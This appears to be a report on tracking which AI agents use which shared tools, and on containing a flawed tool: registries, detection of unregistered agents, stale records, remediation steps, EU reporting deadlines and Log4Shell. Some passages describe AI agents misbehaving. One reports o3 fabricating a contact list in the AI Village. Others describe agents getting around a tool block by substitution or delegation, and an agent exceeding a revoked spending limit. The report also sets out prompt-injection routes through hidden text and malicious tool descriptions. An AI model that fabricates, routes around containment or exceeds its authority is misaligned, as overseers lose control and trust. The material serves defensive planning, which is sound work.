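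The record must also show which provider did the work. In AOS, the governing software may approve several providers for a task, and the system may switch to another if the first one fails. Sharma and Shah therefore require the system to record the address and version of the provider it actually used. For example, an agent that normally uses reader B might have used reader A for an hour during an outage, and its standing configuration wouldn't show that.

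Sharma and Shah use "capability" more narrowly than Szpruch and colleagues, to mean only the promised outcome. They put the agent's authority in a separate delegation record, including permitted actions and data, spending limits, an expiry date and a way to revoke the permission. This separation is convenient for a registry because two agents with the same capability can differ in how much harm they can do.

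The sample entry in the AOS proposal isn't enough to trace a flawed package because it gives the provider's owner and version but no file hash or list of packages. A company would have to add a link to a bill of materials. AOS has not been tested at large scale, and its detailed specification for registering capabilities has not yet been published.

### Remote servers that publish no version

A company can't inspect or pin software that runs on another company's computers. If the operator of a remote tool server publishes no version, the record should give the version as "unknown" and include whatever the company can establish for itself:

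- The operator, the server's address and a security contact.
- The date and time of every session, and which agent connected.
- The version of MCP that the two sides agreed to use.
- A hash of the tool list, taken each time an agent connects.
- The data that agents send and any credentials that the server holds.
- What the operator has said about its packages and how it announces flaws.

The MCP version identifies the rules for exchanging messages. It is easy to mistake for the server's own version, but an operator can replace the server's code without changing the MCP version. A change in the hash of the tool list means the operator has altered a tool's name, description or inputs, but the code can also change while the hash stays the same.

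The session dates can substitute for a version number. If the operator announces that flawed code was running from 3 to 9 June, the company can search for agents that connected during that week. If the operator can't give dates, the company should give every agent that has ever connected the status "under investigation".

AWS recommends a stricter security review for remote servers, covering how they authenticate users, what they do with data and how exposed they are on the network. The record should also include the review's findings, because after a flaw is found they may be the company's only description of what was happening on the server.

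### The AWS and Microsoft registries

For companies that use agents, the AWS guidance describes a registry of tools, while Microsoft's *Discover and inventory existing agents in Agent 365 Registry* describes a registry of agents connected to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant for office work.

| Question | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Which component and version? | Tool name and approved version | Custom actions, but no component versions |
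| What is inside it? | A vulnerability assessment, but no package list | Not described |
| Which agents use it? | No list of agents for each tool | Agents listed with their actions and data sources |
| With what authority? | Required permissions and data classification | Permissions and data sources |
| Who owns it? | Not among the listed fields | Owner of each agent, with a flag for agents that have none |
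| How can someone switch it off? | Remove the tool | Block or remove the agent |
| Can someone search from a tool to its agents? | No such search described | No such search described |

AWS has the information to build the missing search. It advises companies to run automatic checks that agents refer only to approved tools. Those checks have to read each agent's configuration, so an engineer could presumably save the results as an index of which agents refer to each tool.

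Permissions would be a poor guide to which agents use a tool. When a company adds a tool to the AWS gateway, through which agents reach their tools, any agent that can reach the gateway can use that tool unless a separate policy prevents it, so a list based on permissions alone could include almost every agent. The approved version may also differ from the running version. For developers' own machines, AWS describes a list of approved servers that client software typically refreshes every 24 hours, so a change to the list could take a day to reach them.

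In Microsoft's registry, an administrator could check each agent's custom actions for the flawed tool, which might be practical for 30 agents but not for thousands. Even a complete list of the agents that use the tool wouldn't show which have the flawed version, because the documented fields don't include component versions. The registry shows high-severity security alerts for each agent, which might help identify agents that an attacker has already compromised.

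Both descriptions come from short guidance pages, and the products may have search functions not described there. A company that uses both registries could combine them, but only if someone records a common identifier for each tool. Without one, a search can't show whether an AWS entry for "pdf-reader" and a Microsoft custom action called "Read invoice" refer to the same software.

The same difficulty can arise within one organisation's design. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists separate registries for agents, models and MCP servers in its reference architecture for multi-agent systems, but the registry descriptions don't mention links between them. The architecture also includes controls over which agents may use which tools, and these are probably the best place to start adding the bindings.

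## Finding what the inventory misses

Connecting a company's registries helps only with agents and tools that someone has registered correctly. Suppose the invented bank with 60 agents searches its registries and lists 28 agents as exposed. The bank retired two of those 28 last month without updating the registry. Three other agents use an affected server, but their builders never registered them.

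Two measures describe how wrong the list is:

- Precision is the share of listed agents that really are exposed. Here it is 26 out of 28, or 93%.
- Recall is the share of exposed agents that are on the list. The bank has 29 exposed agents, including the three unregistered ones, so recall is 26 out of 29, or 90%.

Recall usually matters more than precision, because nobody will check the agents that the inventory misses. Even 90% recall is not reassuring if one of the missed agents can make payments.

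A broader search of the registry wouldn't find the three missing agents, because they aren't in it. If the bank listed all 60 registered agents, recall would still be 90% and precision would fall to 43%. The bank can measure precision by checking every agent on its list, but it can't calculate recall directly because it doesn't know how many agents it missed.

An inventory can be wrong for four reasons: an agent was never registered, an agent found a new tool while running, a binding is out of date, or a registry entry doesn't match what is running. Each requires a different check.

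### Unregistered agents

An employee can write a working agent in a few dozen lines of code without telling anyone. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) examines how a company could find such agents on its Windows laptops. The table draws on that analysis and adds gateway logs and credential records.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network records | Connections to model providers and remote tool servers | Models that run on the laptop itself, and laptops away from the office network |
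| Gateway logs | Tool calls that pass through the company's gateway | Agents that connect to tools directly |
| Credential use | Accounts that log in to company systems | Agents that share an account or use an employee's |
| Software inventory | Installed products | Home-made scripts, which have no installer |
| Configuration files | Tool servers an agent can use, even when it isn't running | Files in unexpected folders, and tools added later |
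| Scans of laptops | Programs that contact a model and run commands | Agents that run briefly, in a virtual machine or in a vendor's cloud |

Network records show a connection to a model provider but not which program made it, so an approved application and an unapproved script can look identical. The script might also reach the model through a relay, a service that passes requests on under its own name. Canale and Soulis note that Microsoft's tool for discovering cloud applications recognises more than 31,000 of them but can't discover any missing from its catalogue.

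Credential records are useful because even a home-made agent has to log in to reach the bank's data. An account that makes hundreds of database queries overnight, and belongs to no registered agent, deserves a closer look. But this works best when each agent has its own account. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals in which only 36% said their organisations gave agents dedicated identities. Shared service accounts were in use at 43%, and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. (Respondents could give more than one answer.)

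Scanning laptops for suspicious behaviour produces many false alarms, because ordinary developer software also connects to the internet and runs commands. Canale and Soulis tested this with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, including "behavioural twins" that behaved like agents but contacted a service unrelated to AI. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. The researchers' scanner, which also identifies the service at the other end of the connection, flagged none of them and found every agent in most of the five runs.

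That is encouraging, but the researchers ran the test on one workstation, and the scanner found an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three. If hourly scans each had an independent one-in-three chance of finding the agent, all eight scans in an eight-hour period would miss it about 4% of the time. But real agents often run on a schedule, and hourly scans would never find one that always finishes a few minutes before the scan.

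### How many organisations have a current registry?

In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit security group, only 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry or inventory of their agents. The online survey collected 285 responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

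Some of the other 79% also had records. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 32% had a record that wasn't real-time, another 32% planned to build one within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. Organisations most often kept their registry in a custom or standalone database, and next most often in the system that manages employees' logins. Even a real-time registry may not contain bindings, so the share of organisations that could trace a flawed tool to its agents may be well below 21%.

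Newer surveys cover related questions but don't update the 21% figure. In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) collected 418 responses for a survey paid for by Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents. In the previous year, 82% of respondents had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents. Respondents may have since registered the agents they found, so the press release's headline goes too far in saying that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents.

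The January survey also found that 21% of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents, a figure unrelated to the earlier 21%. This low share helps explain entries like the bank's two retired agents. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports a third similar figure from a 2026 survey of 750 business leaders by the software company AvePoint and Osterman Research, in which 21.1% of organisations couldn't account for unsanctioned agent activity.

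Every sponsor sells a product that addresses the problem its survey describes, and the published summaries don't explain how respondents were chosen. The surveys are decent evidence that unregistered agents are common, but not that exactly a fifth of organisations have a good registry. The bank also can't use them to work out how many of its own agents are missing from its inventory.

### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

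The bank can estimate that number by comparing its registry with another list. Suppose its network records show 50 agents, 45 of which are among the 60 in the registry.

The registry therefore contains 45 of the 50 agents in the network records, or 90%. If it contains the same share of all the bank's agents, then 60 is 90% of the total, and the total is about 67:

60 × 50 / 45 ≈ 67

Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked.

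Together, the two lists contain 65 different agents, and the formula gives an estimate of about two more that are on neither. Even if the method's assumptions are correct, random error with numbers this small means the true total could be anywhere from 65 to about 70.

The main assumption, that an unregistered agent is as likely to appear in the network records as a registered one, is often false. A developer's home-made agent that runs a local model on a laptop has no registry entry and may produce no outside traffic, while an approved agent on a company server probably appears in both the registry and the network records.

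Suppose the bank really has 80 agents, divided like this:

| | In network records | Not in network records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Unregistered | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 80 |

The bank has the same three numbers as before, 60, 50 and 45, so its estimate is still 67 agents. But the network records contain 75% of the registered agents and only 25% of the unregistered ones. The formula applies the 75% rate to both groups, so the five unregistered agents in the records lead to an estimate of about seven unregistered agents in total. There are actually 20, so the bank's estimate is 13 too low.

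Errors in the lists can also distort the estimate. If three agents have different names in the two lists and nobody matches them, the overlap falls from 45 to 42 and the estimate rises to 71. If the bank removes the two retired agents from its registry, and neither was in the network records, the overlap stays at 45 and the estimate falls to 64. Staff should clean up both lists before using the formula.

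The best second list doesn't depend on the same habits as the first. An agent's builder might skip both the registry and the gateway to save time, so gateway logs are a poor choice. Database login records may be better, since the builder can't avoid logging in. Even then, the bank should treat the estimate as a warning about how many agents the inventory misses, and start by finding the owners of the five agents that appear only in the network records.

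### Tools found at runtime

A registered agent may use tools that its registry entry doesn't mention. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent approved for writing code and running tests that picks up a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its credentials remain valid, so nothing prompts another review. If the browser tool turns out to have a flaw, a registry search for affected agents won't find this one.

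Gateway logs can show the new tool when the agent calls it. Each day, a company can compare the tools in the logs with the registry and investigate any agent that called a tool not listed in its registry entry. It should also log requests for tool lists, since a malicious tool description can affect an agent that never calls the tool.

The logs have two important gaps. Many MCP servers run on the same machine as the agent and exchange messages with it without using the network, so network logs miss those messages. An agent can also have access to a tool for months before calling it. If the expenses agent uses a currency converter only at the end of the quarter, last week's logs won't show that it can reach one.

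Zhou proposes checking the agent's whole set of tools instead of waiting for it to call one. When the company approves an agent, it computes a hash of the agent's tool configuration and puts the hash in the agent's certificate. Before the agent can use a credential, software computes the hash again from the current configuration. If the two differ, the agent loses access until someone approves the change.

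This would make most runtime additions visible to a registry. It would also interrupt agents whose tools change often, even when the changes are harmless. And it depends on software outside the agent to report the configuration accurately, since a compromised agent could submit the old list.

### Outdated bindings

Tools change quickly enough to make an accurate registry wrong within months. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. They also tested remote servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. A company that connects to such servers could easily have records of connections that no longer work.

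Some updates leave the inventory right about which tools an agent uses but wrong about what those tools can do. *SchemaCaps* (2026), a study of tool updates that don't break old calls, includes a mobile-automation server that added two inputs for local file paths to 37 tools. Because existing calls still worked, the agents' owners might not notice that the tools now accepted file paths.

A scan of configuration files can reveal many outdated bindings in the registry. For example, the registry may link the expenses agent to PDF reader A when the agent's configuration names reader B. But a scan can miss some files. Canale and Soulis's scanner reads configuration files in a user's profile but not those that developers keep inside individual projects. Configuration files also can't show that a remote operator has replaced the software behind an unchanged address.

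The damage from slow updates depends on how often agents change. Suppose each of the bank's agents has a 10% chance of changing a tool in any week, independently of the others and of earlier weeks. The chance that an agent goes 13 weeks without a change is 0.9¹³, or about 25%, so about 75% of agents will have changed at least one tool by then.

| Time since the last update | Agents that have changed a tool | Out of 60 agents |
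|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10% | 6 |
| 4 weeks | 34% | 21 |
| 13 weeks | 75% | 45 |

A bank that updates its registry every quarter would therefore be searching mostly outdated entries by the end of the quarter. Some changes would not affect a particular search, since an agent that swaps its calendar tool still has the same PDF reader, but nobody can tell which entries are still accurate without checking them.

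The calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because real changes tend to cluster. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked entries in the public MCP Registry for 89 days and found that about 1.5% changed on a typical day. Compounding that rate, as in the table, predicts that 73% would change at least once in 89 days, but only about 19% did. Although the 89-day figure rests on a few overlapping groups of servers, the gap was also large after 30 days, when the predicted figure was 36% and the measured figure was 12%.

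The reason is that the same servers kept changing. Among those that Bharti observed often enough to judge, three-quarters never changed, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. The bank's agents could behave the same way. If 12 of the 60 each have a 50% chance of changing in any week and the other 48 never change, the bank still sees six changes a week on average, but after 13 weeks only about 20% of the agents have changed.

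Rechecking only the agents that change most would probably miss many changes. Bharti tested a similar shortcut on the public registry by ranking servers by their past changes. Rechecking the top 5% caught only about 27% of the previously seen servers that changed later, and it couldn't catch new servers, which had no history. Bharti recommends rechecking an entry whenever its hash changes and regularly sweeping the whole catalogue.

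For a company's own agents, the best time to update a binding is when someone deploys the change. The deployment software has a list of the tools it is installing, so it can write the new binding and end the old one automatically. A weekly scan can then check for changes made by hand.

### False entries and what a signature proves

A registry entry can look current but describe the wrong server. *Same Name, Different Server* compared successive versions of 8,900 entries in the public MCP Registry and found 370 servers that kept their name while their remote address moved to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the registry can't distinguish a migration from a takeover, and MCP doesn't notify companies that already use the server.

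A company can detect that a server has moved to a different host by recording the host when it approves the server, then checking network records to see which host agents contact. If the two differ, someone should confirm the move with the operator through a contact the company already had. The comparison won't reveal an attacker who has taken over the original host.

Signed entries can still be wrong. To sign an entry, a publisher uses a secret key to produce a code that depends on the entry's exact content. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that content and that nobody has altered it since. But the signature is just as valid if a careless or malicious publisher signs a wrong entry, or if a thief signs one with a stolen key.

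A signature also doesn't show how a tool behaves. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's MCP server. If an agent asks it to create a repository and supplies only a name, version 1.3 makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private. GitHub could sign both versions honestly, but an agent that switched from 1.4 to 1.3 might publish a company's private code.

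A signature may not cover the code of a remote or closed-source tool. Zhou's scheme hashes the source code of an open-source tool, but for a closed-source tool it hashes only the public description, including the tool's name, version and expected inputs.

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose testing a tool's behaviour directly. When a company approves a tool, it sends the tool a set of test inputs and stores the responses. Later, it sends a random selection of the same inputs and checks whether the responses still match, ignoring details that are supposed to change, such as timestamps.

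The researchers repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over 11 weeks. Seven tools gave different responses even though the server versions were fixed. Three of the seven changed after the researchers reinstalled the same versions. Reinstalling a server can bring in newer versions of its dependencies, which might explain those three cases.

This check works only if one of the test inputs triggers the changed behaviour. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced ten tools with altered versions. For eight of them, a check with 32 inputs accepted the replacement only 0.6% of the time. For the other two, none of the stored inputs revealed the difference, so the check accepted the replacement every time. The check would also accept a PDF reader that returned the correct text while secretly sending a copy elsewhere. Network records might reveal that copy, so it helps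 to use both checks. Some tools are unsafe to test on live systems because the test would have real effects, such as making a payment.

### If the registry is compromised or unavailable

An attacker who can edit the bank's registry can delete the invoice agent's binding to PDF reader A, which keeps that agent off the list when the bank searches for agents affected by the flaw. The attacker could also approve a malicious tool or change a version number so that a flawed server looks fixed. Someone who can only read the registry still learns which agents can make payments and which accounts they use.

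Signing each entry doesn't prevent the deletion, because the remaining entries are still valid. The bank needs a record of the complete set. One approach is a log in which each change includes a hash of the change before it, so removing an old change breaks the sequence. An attacker with full control could rebuild the whole log, so the bank should regularly save the latest hash on a system that the registry's administrators can't edit.

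If the bank discovers such an attack, it shouldn't trust any search it has run since the last copy of the registry it can verify. It can rebuild the bindings from configuration files, gateway logs and network records if the attacker couldn't change those too. Comparing the registry with the logs wouldn't be a reliable check if one administrator account controlled both.

The registry could also be offline when responders need it, since a flaw in a shared tool may force the bank to shut down the servers that host it. A daily read-only copy, kept elsewhere, would let responders search anyway. At the 10% weekly rate of change, a copy one day old would be wrong about roughly one of the 60 agents. Responders should practise using the copy to make sure they can open it.

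The risk is greater if agents consult the registry before each tool call. If they stop when they can't reach it, one outage halts all of them. If they carry on without checking, an attacker can bypass the approval process by taking the registry offline. A reasonable compromise is to let agents rely on recent approvals for a short time, but only for actions that can't do much harm, such as reading public documents, while payments wait until the registry is back. A registry used this way is itself a shared component, so it should have its own entry, with a binding for every agent that depends on it.

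## Containing the flaw and re-approving agents

A list of exposed agents doesn't stop any of them from calling the flawed tool. Suppose the company with the invoice agent learns that PDF reader A will run code hidden in an embedded attachment. Its response might go like this:

| Roughly when | Step | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Restrict the tool | Blocks calls to the document server |
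| First hour | Preserve the logs | Copies the agents' and server's logs to another system |
| First day | Replace credentials | Disables the server's account and creates a new one |
| First days | Patch | Builds a clean server with the fixed package |
| First weeks | Check for compromise | Looks for what an attacker did, changed or left behind |
| Before each agent resumes | Re-approve | Tests the fixed reader and, for some agents, the whole workflow |
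| Before closing the case | Confirm | Checks that no copy of the affected version still runs |

Blocking calls keeps new malicious PDFs away from the reader, but code an attacker has already planted on the server can run without any agent calling it. The company should therefore also cut the server's outgoing connections. It should leave the machine on until someone has copied its working memory, because switching it off erases evidence of what was running. It should also suspend automatic log deletion and copy whatever the agents have stored before anyone cleans it up.

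### Gateway or agent by agent?

A shared gateway is usually the quickest place to block a tool. If 18 agents use the document server and an engineer needs 20 minutes to change and restart each one, the job takes six hours, while adding a gateway rule might take five minutes.

| | Block at the gateway | Change each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | One change for all agents that use the gateway | One change per agent |
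| Agents that connect directly | No effect | Works |
| Unregistered agents | Works if they use the gateway | Misses them |
| Services that stop | All that need the tool, unless the rule makes exceptions | Only those the company chooses |

AWS warns that agents can bypass a registry that exists only as a document and recommends making tools reachable only through a gateway. A company that hasn't done this can set the document server's firewall to refuse every connection. Neither measure affects a copy of the reader on a developer's laptop.

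For laptops, AWS relies on the list of approved servers. When the company removes a server from the list, the client software shuts down the local copy and helps prevent the developer from adding it again. Clients usually refresh the list once a day. If those refreshes are spread evenly over the day, only a quarter of clients will have stopped the reader after six hours. Clients also fetch the list when they start, so asking developers to restart them is faster.

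A block can also miss work in progress. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a purchasing agent whose owner halves its spending limit during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The system has to check permissions at each call so that revoking one interrupts a running task. Stopping an agent may not be enough, because any sub-agents it has launched can keep running. The paper recommends passing the shutdown signal down to them and giving them a time limit in case it doesn't arrive.

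### When the tool stops working

Blocking the reader also stops legitimate work. According to the company's record, staff can enter invoices by hand, which may be fine for a day but not for a month. Szpruch and colleagues describe less drastic forms of containment, including a safe mode, limits on particular tools and having a person take over. Here, the gateway could reject only PDFs with attachments, as long as it doesn't use the same flawed package to detect the attachments.

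An agent that can't reach reader A may find another way to do its task. The text-extraction capability also permits reader B, so the invoice agent might switch to that. The switch is fine if reader B has different parsing code, but it defeats the block if both readers contain the flawed package. An agent that can run commands might install its own PDF library, and one that can delegate might forward the file to an agent that still has access.

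The company should block every tool that contains the package, name the substitutes it will allow, and check the logs for tools that agents started calling after the block. It should record a binding for each substitute in case that tool also has a flaw.

The agent may also guess when information is missing. In another example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a booking agent receives an incomplete travel request, fills the gaps with assumptions, and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the request instead arrives as a form with visibly empty fields, the agent stops and asks. The invoice workflow should likewise stop if the amount is missing.

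### Credentials and the patch

Anyone who ran code on the document server could have copied the credentials it used. The server's account, `svc-documents`, can read every shared folder, so the company should disable the account at once, even if nobody has found evidence of theft. Changing the password may not end open sessions, so the company should revoke those and any access tokens separately.

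Accounts other than the server's own may also be at risk. If someone saved a database password in a shared folder, the attacker could have read it. The company should also replace any credentials that agents sent to the server.

New credentials should go only on a clean server. If they go on the old server while the attacker's code is still running, the attacker gets them too. When there are signs of an attack, patching the old server isn't enough, because the patch closes the original way in but leaves any other access the attacker has created. Building a new server from trusted files is safer.

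### False content that survives the patch

Patching the reader fixes its future output, but not what agents have already saved. Suppose an attacker used the flaw to make the reader report a new bank account for a supplier, and the invoice agent stored the account number in its memory. When the next genuine invoice arrives, the fixed reader extracts the text correctly, but the agent adds the stored account number and proposes a payment to the attacker. A security scan may miss this because the stored number looks ordinary.

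*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a real case in which false content persisted, although it came from a model's invention and not a flawed tool. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment, were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, made up a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file named after the list, and agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. This suggests deleting false content rather than leaving it in place with a correction.

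The company can restore an agent's memory from a checkpoint, an earlier saved copy, but it has to choose one from before the flawed version went live. If that happened on 1 June and the company discovered the flaw on 20 June, a checkpoint from 19 June could still contain the false account number. One from 31 May wouldn't, but restoring it would delete almost three weeks of legitimate notes. The agent would have to rebuild those from the original documents, using the fixed reader.

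Deleting only the notes dated 1 to 20 June could leave false content behind, because the agent might have written a summary on 25 June based on a note from 10 June. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends taint tracing, in which software tags each piece of data with its origin and carries the tag through every later stage. The company could then use the tags to find everything derived from reader A's output, rather than having someone piece together the connections from logs.

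Content that has reached another agent is harder to remove. A search for the original text may miss a summary that uses different words. Some systems rephrase messages between agents to disrupt hidden instructions, but an accurate paraphrase would preserve a false account number. If the other agent belongs to a different organisation, the company can only ask that organisation to delete what it received.

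### Who retests and who approves

Szpruch and colleagues call for new tests after an update to a model, tool, prompt or memory, an expansion of authority, signs of drift, or an incident. Containing one flaw can involve several of these. The patch is a tool update, and cleaning an agent's memory is a memory update. Switching to reader B is another tool update, even if it lasts only a week. If someone exploited the flaw, that is also an incident.

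The business team that owns the agent proposes the changes, reruns the tests and updates the monitoring. Independent risk staff then review the evidence and decide whether to approve the agent, so that the team that most wants it back doesn't decide alone that it is safe. Security and operations staff check that the controls and logs still work and that agents can't bypass them.

### A component test or a fuller review?

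A bank can decide how much to retest by adapting five dimensions from Szpruch and colleagues. They call for more review when a validated capability is put to a new use that increases the agent's agency, authority, impact or exposure, or reduces recoverability, compared with what the bank has already approved.

Suppose two of the bank's agents use a document reader that returns hidden text, such as white letters on a white page. An attacker could use this to give an agent instructions that staff can't see. The fixed version leaves hidden text out, and the bank has found no sign that anyone exploited the flaw.

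| Dimension | Customer-check agent | Credit memo agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agency: how independently it works | Writes a summary in a few fixed steps | Retrieves documents, calculates, drafts and releases |
| Authority: what it may do | Read documents | Release a memo outside the bank |
| Impact: how much a failure matters | A misleading internal summary | A bad lending decision or a leak |
| Exposure: how open it is to outside input | Reads customers' documents | Reads borrowers' and third parties' documents |
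| Recoverability: how easily staff can detect and reverse a failure | Staff can correct the summary | The bank can't recall a released memo |

Read literally, the rule wouldn't require a fuller review of either agent. The bank has already approved the memo agent's authority to release documents, and the patch doesn't add to it. But the bank gave that approval assuming that the agent and the human approver were reading the same text. After a flaw, the bank should also ask whether its original ratings were too low.

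For the customer-check agent, the answer is probably no. Staff review its summaries and can correct them, and it can't send anything out. The bank can test the reader in isolation, using the usual extraction tests and PDFs with hidden text. If the reader passes, the agent can resume, and other agents in the same position can rely on the same result.

The memo agent was more exposed than the bank had realised, because outsiders could influence it with text that the approver couldn't see. It needs the component test and a test of the whole workflow. Reviewers should give the agent a document containing a false claim of approval and confirm that the software still blocks the release.

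They should also reconsider approvals that people gave while the flawed reader was in use. An approval record can be authentic even if the approver relied on a memo with false figures.

Szpruch and colleagues want high-impact workflows to keep enough evidence to replay a run. The bank could use this evidence to rerun old documents through the fixed reader and compare the results with the original memos. Any difference would identify a memo that the flaw may have affected. They also recommend turning incidents into regression tests, which staff repeat after later changes, so the PDFs with hidden text should be added permanently to the reader's tests.

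Read-only access doesn't always justify the shorter route. The customer-check agent would need a fuller review if another agent acted on its summaries without a human check, or if its team gave it a new tool during the outage. A flaw that let an attacker run code would also be more serious, because the attacker might have copied customers' identity documents.

### Confirming that the affected version is gone

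An updated registry entry doesn't prove that the old version has stopped running. The company should compare the file hash of every running copy with the hash of the fixed version, and then look for copies that aren't running. For example, both production hosts might have the fix while the template for starting a third host at busy times still contains the old reader. The flaw would then come back at the end of the month. Backups and switched-off laptops can cause the same problem.

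If the company removes the old version from its approved list, the automatic checks that AWS recommends will flag any agent configuration that still refers to it. Those checks won't detect an old program running under a new label, so the company still needs to compare hashes.

Before closing the case, the company should withdraw any temporary permissions and settle the status of every agent still marked "under investigation". It should also repeat the search after the next busy period, when machines and agents that rarely run will have been active.

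### When many organisations share the tool

A company can block a compromised public tool for its own agents, but not for anyone else's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, proposes four controls for this situation:

- Publishers sign each release, so that an agent can check where a tool came from before calling it.
- Registry operators vet tools and can revoke a compromised one, with the revocation reaching clients quickly.
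- Agents treat a tool's output as untrusted, and remove or isolate anything that looks like an instruction.
- Agents log the tool's responses, so that investigators from several organisations can reconstruct what happened.

These proposals accompany a hypothetical attack in which malicious instructions spread to dozens of organisations within hours. A client that refreshes its list of approved tools once a day could receive the revocation too late. Signing wouldn't help if the attacker got the malicious update into an official release. Revocation would stop further calls to the tool, but each organisation would still have to clean its own agents' memories.

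Organisations that share a platform can agree in advance to report incidents to one another. But on the open internet, no single operator can halt an attack that spreads across several registries and marketplaces. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that nobody has brought the operators together to arrange a joint shutdown or rollback. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's service.

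Revoking an agent's identity is difficult for similar reasons. A decentralised system has no reliable way to tell everyone who might accept a credential that it is no longer valid. Short-lived credentials limit the damage, but they are awkward for long-running agents.

### EU reporting deadlines

Legal deadlines can expire long before a company has finished this work. Two EU laws matter most here. The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of software and hardware products, and its reporting duties were due to apply from 11 September 2026. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial entities, such as banks and insurers. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a law firm's guide written before the September date, gives these deadlines:

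| | Cyber Resilience Act | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The product's manufacturer | The financial entity |
| What they report | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | A major incident involving information and communication technology |
| First report | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware |
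| Second report | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | For a vulnerability, 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available; for an incident, one month after the second report | Within one month |

Addleshaw Goddard doesn't specify when DORA's 72-hour and one-month periods begin, so a bank should take those starting points from the regulation and its technical standards.

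The EU's Cyber Resilience Act defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under their own name or trademark, even free of charge. The vendor of PDF reader A would normally qualify. A company that builds an invoice agent only for itself probably wouldn't, because it doesn't market the agent, but a bank that gives customers an app under its own brand might. Placing a product on the market requires a commercial activity, so a volunteer who maintains a free parsing package probably has no duty to report. The Act doesn't cover software that users only access remotely, unless it supports the functions of a covered product. This could exclude many remote tool servers.

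A serious flaw alone doesn't start the reporting period. Under the Act, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on their own machine doesn't meet that definition. According to Addleshaw Goddard, European Commission guidance treats a manufacturer as aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. A customer's complaint or a news report could prompt that assessment.

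Article 14, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), requires the manufacturer to use a single reporting platform to simultaneously notify the national computer security incident response team designated as coordinator and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

A manufacturer has to report an exploited flaw in its finished product even if the flaw comes from someone else's package. It doesn't have to report the flaw if attackers can't exploit it in that product, for instance because the vulnerable code is unreachable, or if nobody has exploited it there. The manufacturer may therefore have to make a "not affected" judgement within a day and defend it later. Breaching the reporting duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

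A malicious tool update may count as a severe incident, since that category includes introducing malicious code into a product or its users' systems. A malicious tool description is a less clear case because it acts on the model through plain text rather than code.

Under DORA, the bank must submit its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the bank becomes aware of an attack at 10:00 on Monday and classifies it as major at 15:00, the report is due by 19:00 that day. If it doesn't classify the attack until 08:00 on Tuesday, the report is due by 10:00 that morning because of the 24-hour limit. If the attack also exposed personal data, the bank may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

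## Actual flaws in shared agent tools

An organisation can't block a flawed component, or report it to a regulator, until it knows where the component is. In December 2021, a flaw in a package called Log4j forced organisations around the world to find out where they were using it, all at the same time. That search is well documented, although it didn't involve AI agents.

### Log4Shell and the missing customer list

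Log4j is a free package that Java programs use to keep a log of their activity. In 2013, its volunteer maintainers accepted a new feature that turned out to have a flaw. An attacker who could get a specially written message into the log could run code on the machine. An engineer at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, reported it to the maintainers in November 2021, and it became public on 9 December. The flaw, which became known as Log4Shell, received the highest possible severity score.

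According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), nobody had a full list of Log4j's users or of the products that contained it. Developers had built it into thousands of other packages, often so deep that the people running the finished product didn't know it was there and common scanning methods had trouble finding it. CISA opened a public list of affected products on 13 December. By then attackers had been looking for vulnerable systems for days. One technology company saw a jump in scanning for them less than two hours after the flaw became public.

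One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response, about 16 years of full-time work for one person. That total includes patching, so it doesn't show how much time was spent finding Log4j.

Organisations also had to keep checking, because researchers went on to find more flaws in versions that were supposed to be safe:

| Date (2021) | What the new version fixed | Version to install |
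|---|---|---|
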